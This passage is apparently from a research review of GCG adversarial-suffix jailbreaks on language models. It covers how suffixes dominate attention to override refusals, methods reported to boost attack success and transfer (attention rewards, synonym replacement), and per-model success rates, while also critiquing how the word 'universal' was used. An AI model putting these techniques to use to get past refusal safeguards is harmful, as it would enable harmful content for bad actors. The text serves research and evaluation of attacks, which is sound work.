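The refusal direction describes where a suffix moves a model's internal state. To learn how the suffix does this, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. They looked at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the last one they measured how much of the combined information from earlier tokens came from the suffix and how much from the request.

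Successful GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, and the request contributed less. Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens consistently made successful jailbreaks fail. Copying the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks work.

On Gemma2-2B, suffixes that dominated attention more strongly also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Rewarding this kind of attention during the search raised the average success rate across requests from 11% to 21% on Gemma, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These interventions are stronger causal evidence than Ball and colleagues', but they concern suffixes that work on many requests to one model. GCG suffixes seem to exploit the same mechanism in three model families, but a suffix that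 dominates attention in one may not do so in another.

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how a suffix affected two models. They had each model complete a short sentence about the intent of a prompt, then removed the prompt's tokens one at a time to see how much each affected the completion. They call a token's share of the total effect its perceived importance. In their example, the suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the words that revealed the harmful purpose accounted for about 7% each. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffix's share fell to 35%, the shares of those words nearly doubled, and the model refused.

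Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix distracts the source model from the harmful words but does not distract the target, because the search has overfitted to the source's parameters. To support this, they swapped the two halves of the suffix. Its share on the source fell from 63% to 40%, and the source refused as well. This shows that the suffix was fragile, but swapping its halves is not much like moving it to another model. The detailed shares also come from a single request.

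To avoid overfitting, they propose replacing neutral words in the request with near-synonyms so that no part of the prompt stands out. They report that this succeeds on 100% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 1.4% for GCG, but they counted successes by phrase matching. On GPT-4, their method's success rate fell from 97.7% to 63.6% when a model also checked whether the replies were harmful. The large gap between the two methods on Llama-2 suggests that synonym replacement transfers better, though changing a request's words can also make it less harmful.

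### Failure inside a family

Most of these explanations do not easily account for the failure of suffixes to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. If shared ancestry explains transfer, suffixes should transfer well between such close relatives, and the same is probably true if overall similarity explains it. Angell and colleagues found that distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity, and they suggest that models in a family are already about as alike as distillation can make them. However, they did not include Llama 2 in their comparison, and their score for pairs of models could be high even where few jailbreaks worked.

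In a second example, the best suffix from Chameleon-7B gained 32.5 points on LLaVA, an unrelated model, but only 6.3 on the larger Chameleon-30B. Chameleon-30B refused nearly every plain request, so the suffix had more refusals to overcome.

The distinction between text and representations doesn't predict these failures either, since a suffix is text whichever model reads it. It helps more to distinguish models fine-tuned from the same weights, like those that shared soft prompts, from related models with entirely different weights, like two sizes of Llama 2. But text suffixes can fail to transfer even between models with the same base model, as Vicuna's did on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

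Suffix push is consistent with a suffix failing to transfer between models in the same family, because the suffix can have a large push on one model and a small push on the other. But predicting the failure from suffix push requires measuring it on the second model too, and Ball and colleagues tested no pair from the same family.

Only Lin and colleagues' explanation, that a suffix overfits to the exact parameters of its source model, predicts the failure on a sibling whose parameters differ. But it also predicts failure on every other model, and in Lin and colleagues' own tests, suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 92.3% of requests to Vicuna-13B. That figure is probably much too high, since Eddoubi and colleagues found little sign of such transfer with GPT-4 as the judge. Still, overfitting doesn't easily explain the Chameleon suffix that worked on LLaVA, or the strings from Qwen3-4B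 that kept much of their effect on Qwen3 models up to 235B.

Two factors together would explain these results better. A suffix may lose some of its strength on any new model, and models may differ in how strong a suffix must be to make them comply. A suffix that kept half its strength could then work on an unrelated model that takes little to jailbreak, but fail on a closely related one that takes nearly full strength. This would also explain the asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, and why suffixes from many different sources so easily jailbroke GPT-3.5.

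Researchers could test this on open models by taking suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat and measuring their push on Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, which share a base model. If the suffixes lose about the same proportion of their push on both but work only on Vicuna, the two models differ in how much push it takes to make them comply. If the suffixes keep much more of their push on Vicuna, the two Llama 2 chat models differ internally despite their common training recipe.

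## What "universal" meant

Suffixes generated on Vicuna often worked on GPT-3.5 but failed on Llama 2. Whether those failures contradict the 2023 claim depends on what "universal" meant, and the word could stand for at least five claims. Let *R*(*g*, *s*) be the share of harmful requests that model *g* complies with when suffix *s* is added to them, and let *t* be the share an experimenter requires to count a suffix as working.

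| Claim | With explicit quantifiers |
|---|---|
| One suffix works for most requests to one model | For a given model *f*, there is an *s* with *R*(*f*, *s*) ≥ *t* |
| One suffix works on most models | There is an *s* such that *R*(*g*, *s*) ≥ *t* for most *g* |
| Every model has a suffix that works on it | For every *g*, there is an *s* with *R*(*g*, *s*) ≥ *t* |
| The search method usually produces suffixes that transfer | If *S* is the suffix from one run, then with probability above 1/2, *R*(*g*, *S*) ≥ *t* for most *g* outside the search |
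| A suffix keeps working over time | *R*(*g*′, *s*) ≥ *t* for every later version *g*′ of the same model |

Even if every model has a suffix that works on it, there may be no single suffix that works on most models. For example, each of three models could have one working suffix that fails on the other two. Finding one suffix that works on most models proves that such a suffix exists, but showing that the method finds them reliably requires many separate searches, and showing that a suffix keeps working requires repeated tests over time.

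### What the 2023 paper defined and tested

Zou and colleagues defined "universal" in terms of requests. A universal attack aims to find a string that makes a model respond affirmatively to "any choice of instruction". They measured universality as the success rate on the requests used in the search and on held-out ones. They used a separate term, "transferable", for attacks that work on other models. In their review of earlier research, an adversarial example is transferable if it also fools similar models "with some nonzero probability". By that definition, a suffix transferred to Claude 2, which complied with 1.8% of requests with the suffix and none without it.

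"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" directly tested whether one suffix works across many requests to the same model, using one suffix for Vicuna-7B and another for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The suffixes succeeded on 98% and 84% of new requests, respectively. The paper concluded that universal attacks "clearly exist in these models", which the results support if "universal" means most requests rather than every request.

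The transfer test used three suffixes on five closed models and a group of open ones. Reported success rates were close to 100% on several open models that were not used in the search for suffixes. But one of these was Pythia-12B, where asking for a reply that began with "Sure, here's" worked about as well, so its high rate is not evidence that suffixes transfer.

Zou and colleagues only implied that every model has a working suffix. They cited a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that training which reduces unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves a model open to adversarial prompts, and said their own results were consistent with it. But they reported searching directly for single-model suffixes on only two models, and they could not run GCG on Claude 2 to check whether it had its own suffix.

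Zou and colleagues came close to a claim about the method when they described their results as the first to show "reliable transfer" across a wide assortment of models. Three searches can't establish that, because even if only half of all searches produced a transferable suffix, three in a row would succeed one time in eight. It also isn't clear that all three succeeded, because the paper gives only the better result of the two Vicuna suffixes on each closed model. They didn't claim that a suffix would keep working, and they expected their published examples to stop working.

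### Title, abstract and captions

The title, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, lists universality and transferability as separate properties. The abstract's wording on transferability became stronger between versions, though neither wording specifies a success rate. In the version dated 28 July 2023, Zou and colleagues called their prompts "quite transferable", a phrase that TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* (2023) quoted that August. In the December 2023 revision, they changed it to "highly transferable", although the paper still reported a success rate of 2.1% for Claude 2.

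The caption to the opening figure makes a much stronger claim than the abstract. It says one prompt can elicit "arbitrary harmful behaviors from these models with high probability", and "these models" include ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. If that were true, a single suffix would usually work for any harmful request on each of them. The paper's own results contradict this for Claude 2, the version of Claude in the figure. The caption to the chart of success rates is easier to defend. It describes the suffixes as transferring to models with different vocabularies, architectures, sizes and training methods, and they do transfer to some models of each kind.

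Zou and colleagues are more careful in the discussion. They call it a "very notable trend" that the attacks succeeded less often on newer models, and concede that this is some evidence against the prediction that attacks will keep defeating any aligned model. They also argue that Vicuna's link to ChatGPT may have exaggerated the trend. Loose wording in the introduction sometimes understates the attack, as when it gives a 2.1% success rate for "Claude", although Claude 1 had complied with 47.9% of requests under the same any-success count.

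### An established term with a second use

Image researchers had used "universal" for patterns that work across inputs since 2016. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, gives the usual definition. A pattern *v* is universal for a classifier *k* if

*P*(*k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *x* is a random image and *δ* is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. There is also a limit on how large the pattern can be. "Universal" here means "for most images", though the survey's own prose also describes one perturbation that fools classifiers on "all images".

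How many images count as "most" depends on *δ*. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), reports that patterns computed from only 2,000 images changed the answers of ImageNet classifiers about half the time. Such a pattern is universal if *δ* is 0.5 but not if it is 0.1. The survey therefore prefers a term that includes both *δ* and the size limit. It also explains that the patterns were called universal because they work across images "(as opposed to models)".

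By this convention, Zou and colleagues used the word correctly, and their title made two distinct claims. Ben-Tov and colleagues still used it that way in 2025 and treated universality as a matter of degree, so one suffix can be more universal than another on the same model.

Readers who took "universal" to mean "across models" had a precedent too. In the paper that introduced the term, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote of "cross-model universality" when they tested their patterns on other networks. The 2023 caption about one prompt and four chatbots encouraged the same reading, and much of the paper's news value came from the attack on commercial products. TechTalks singled out the attack's "transferability across tasks and models", using "transferability" both for working across tasks and for working across models.

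Liao and Sun used "universal" in yet another sense. They call AmpleGCG, a generator that writes new suffixes for each request, "universal to any harmful queries". Each request may have some suffix that works, which is a weaker property than having one suffix that works for every request.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have since used "universal jailbreak" to mean one approach that works across many forbidden questions on one system. It need not work on any other company's model. The approach also need not be a fixed string. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on filtering prompts and replies, counts the GCG method itself as a universal jailbreak strategy. Anthropic kept the term for the 2026 sequel, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

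### How later papers repeated the claim

By April 2024, according to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 results had "led to the belief" that suffixes transfer universally across models. They also attributed that claim to Zou and colleagues, whose closest wording was "reliable transfer" of universal attacks. Calling the transfer universal, rather than the attacks, makes the claim much stronger.

Other papers left out the details. In one sentence of their related-work review, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) write in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that the 2023 suffixes "successfully transfer across model families", without naming a source, a target or a rate. Their own experiment shows how much such a sentence can leave open. They discovered by accident that adding one character to the end of the chat template, outside the user's message, made many open models comply with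 harmful requests.

| Model | Normal template (%) | With the extra character (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 | 97 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 | 64 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 | 54 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 | 37 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 | 11 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They count this as a successful attack on six of the eight models. If success requires compliance with at least half of the requests, the number is five. If it requires a gain of at least 50 points, it is three, and the character no longer counts as working on most models. They judged replies by phrase matching, which agreed with their own reading on 74 of 80 replies.

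In 2025, Gupta and colleagues went further, calling the transfer of text jailbreaks between language models "well-established" and citing the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues as the most prominent example. They list Google's Gemini among the models the attack broke, but Zou and colleagues tested PaLM-2 and Bard. Google later renamed Bard to Gemini, which may explain the error, but a reader would reasonably assume that the attack had worked on a newer model.

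Gupta and colleagues also put the effect of a Vicuna suffix at around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM-2. That is close to the average gain over the plain request, 23.3 points. The gain was 2.6 points on Claude 1 and 26 to 33 points on the other three models. The average leaves out Claude 2, where the gain was zero, and including it lowers the average to 18.7 points.

Ball and colleagues likewise called transferability "empirically well-established", though they wrote that suffixes are "often" transferable, which is easier to support. Their claim covers transfer to new requests as well as to new models, and the evidence for new requests is much stronger. Zico Kolter co-wrote both their paper and the 2023 one.

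In one documented case, researchers relied on the claim and got a misleading result. In *Jailbreak steering generalization* (2024), a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, Ball and Panickssery asked whether different jailbreaks work through similar changes inside a model. They tried to block one kind of jailbreak by adjusting the model's activations with a pattern taken from another kind. In the original text, Ball listed "the universal jailbreak" of the 2023 paper among the attacks and used Vicuna-13B v1.5 for every experiment.

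A reader, Jannes Elstner, asked why suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B when the 2023 paper reported over 95%, and suspected that a stricter judge was the reason. Nina Panickssery replied that she and Ball had reused existing GCG suffixes without optimising them again for the model and the request, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". They added results for suffixes tailored to each request, which Panickssery described as consistent with other effective jailbreaks. The post now distinguishes universal suffixes from prompt-specific ones. The research later appeared as Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), *Understanding Jailbreak Success*.

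The 3% does not cleanly measure transfer between models, because the reused suffixes were tested on a new model and new requests at once and could have failed for either reason. Readers may also have missed a change of model because both versions are called "Vicuna". Version 1.5 has a different base model from the Vicuna used in the 2023 searches, so even a suffix optimised on "Vicuna-13B" in July 2023 would have had to transfer to different weights.

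### "Reliably" and "consistently"

Meade and colleagues, who rejected the claim, defined GCG as unreliable if most runs fail to find a good suffix. They defined transfer as inconsistent if a suffix from one source set does not transfer to a majority of other models. They urged later researchers to state how many runs they had made and to test the results on an extensive set of models.

The definitions improve on "highly transferable", but they don't give a success rate at which a suffix counts as good or as having transferred. The choice of threshold can change the conclusion. In 2023, the suffix from the Vicuna and Guanaco search raised success by at least 20 points on four of the five closed models, so it transferred consistently if a 20-point gain is enough. If the required gain is 40 points, it transferred only to GPT-3.5.

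Whether a suffix works on a majority of models also depends on which models the experimenters include. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes from Vicuna-7B on 12 other models, six of them preference-optimised, so a suffix had to work on seven to reach a majority. A suffix that broke every fine-tuned-only model and no preference-optimised one would have counted as inconsistent. If the test had included two more models like Koala, and the suffix had broken those too, it would have counted as consistent.

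The paper's original title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, makes sense only if the second "universal" means "across models". In the older sense, "across requests", it conflicts with the paper's own finding that suffixes that worked on models that had only been fine-tuned usually worked on new requests too. The paper was later renamed *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, which gives the topic but not a conclusion.

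### Can open models refute a claim about closed ones?

Meade and colleagues wrote that their results did not contradict the 2023 results, and also that they had evidence "refuting previous claims about reliable universal transfer". Both statements can be true, since the 2023 measurements may be sound even if the general claim drawn from them is wrong. How far results from 13 open models can refute that claim depends on which version of it is meant.

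The claim that suffixes transfer to every aligned model is false, since Claude 2 was already an exception in 2023. Failures on open models can't refute the narrower claim that some suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, and Meade and colleagues reproduced that transfer themselves. Whether suffixes transfer to most models is harder to settle, because the 13 open models came from eight families and the five closed ones from three companies, and nobody chose either group at random.

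Resistance in open models also doesn't reliably predict resistance in closed ones. GPT-3.5 is preference-optimised, like the open models that resisted best, but it was one of the easiest targets in every study that compared it with other closed models.

The results can be compared directly on Llama 2. In their abstract, Zou and colleagues list LLaMA-2-Chat among the open models on which their Vicuna suffix produced objectionable content. Meade and colleagues made nine suffixes from similar source sets and got no harmful reply from Llama-2-7B-Chat. That result is compatible with occasional success in 2023, especially under a looser judge, but not with frequent success.

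### The 2023 claim with its scope restored

When they reviewed earlier work, Zou and colleagues summarised a result by Jones and colleagues with its scope intact: roughly half of a set of three-token prompts optimised on GPT-2 to produce toxic text also worked on davinci-002, an OpenAI model. Their own headline could have taken a similar form:

*In tests published in July 2023, we optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and 13B and a third on those models plus Guanaco-7B and 13B, using 25 requests. We then added them to 388 other requests from the same collection. The most successful of these suffixes drew compliance on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, 35% to GPT-4 (March 2023 snapshot), 38% to Claude Instant 1 and 2% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 2%, 8%, 0% and 0%. On PaLM-2, where we counted a success if any of eight replies complied, the rate was 36%, compared with 0% without a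 suffix. If we count a request as broken when any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, succeeded, the rates are 87%, 47%, 48% and 2% for the first four models and 66% for PaLM-2.*

A full statement would also name the judge, which the paper describes only loosely. A title or news report could say more briefly that suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on many requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Instant 1 and PaLM-2 in mid-2023, and on almost none to Claude 2.
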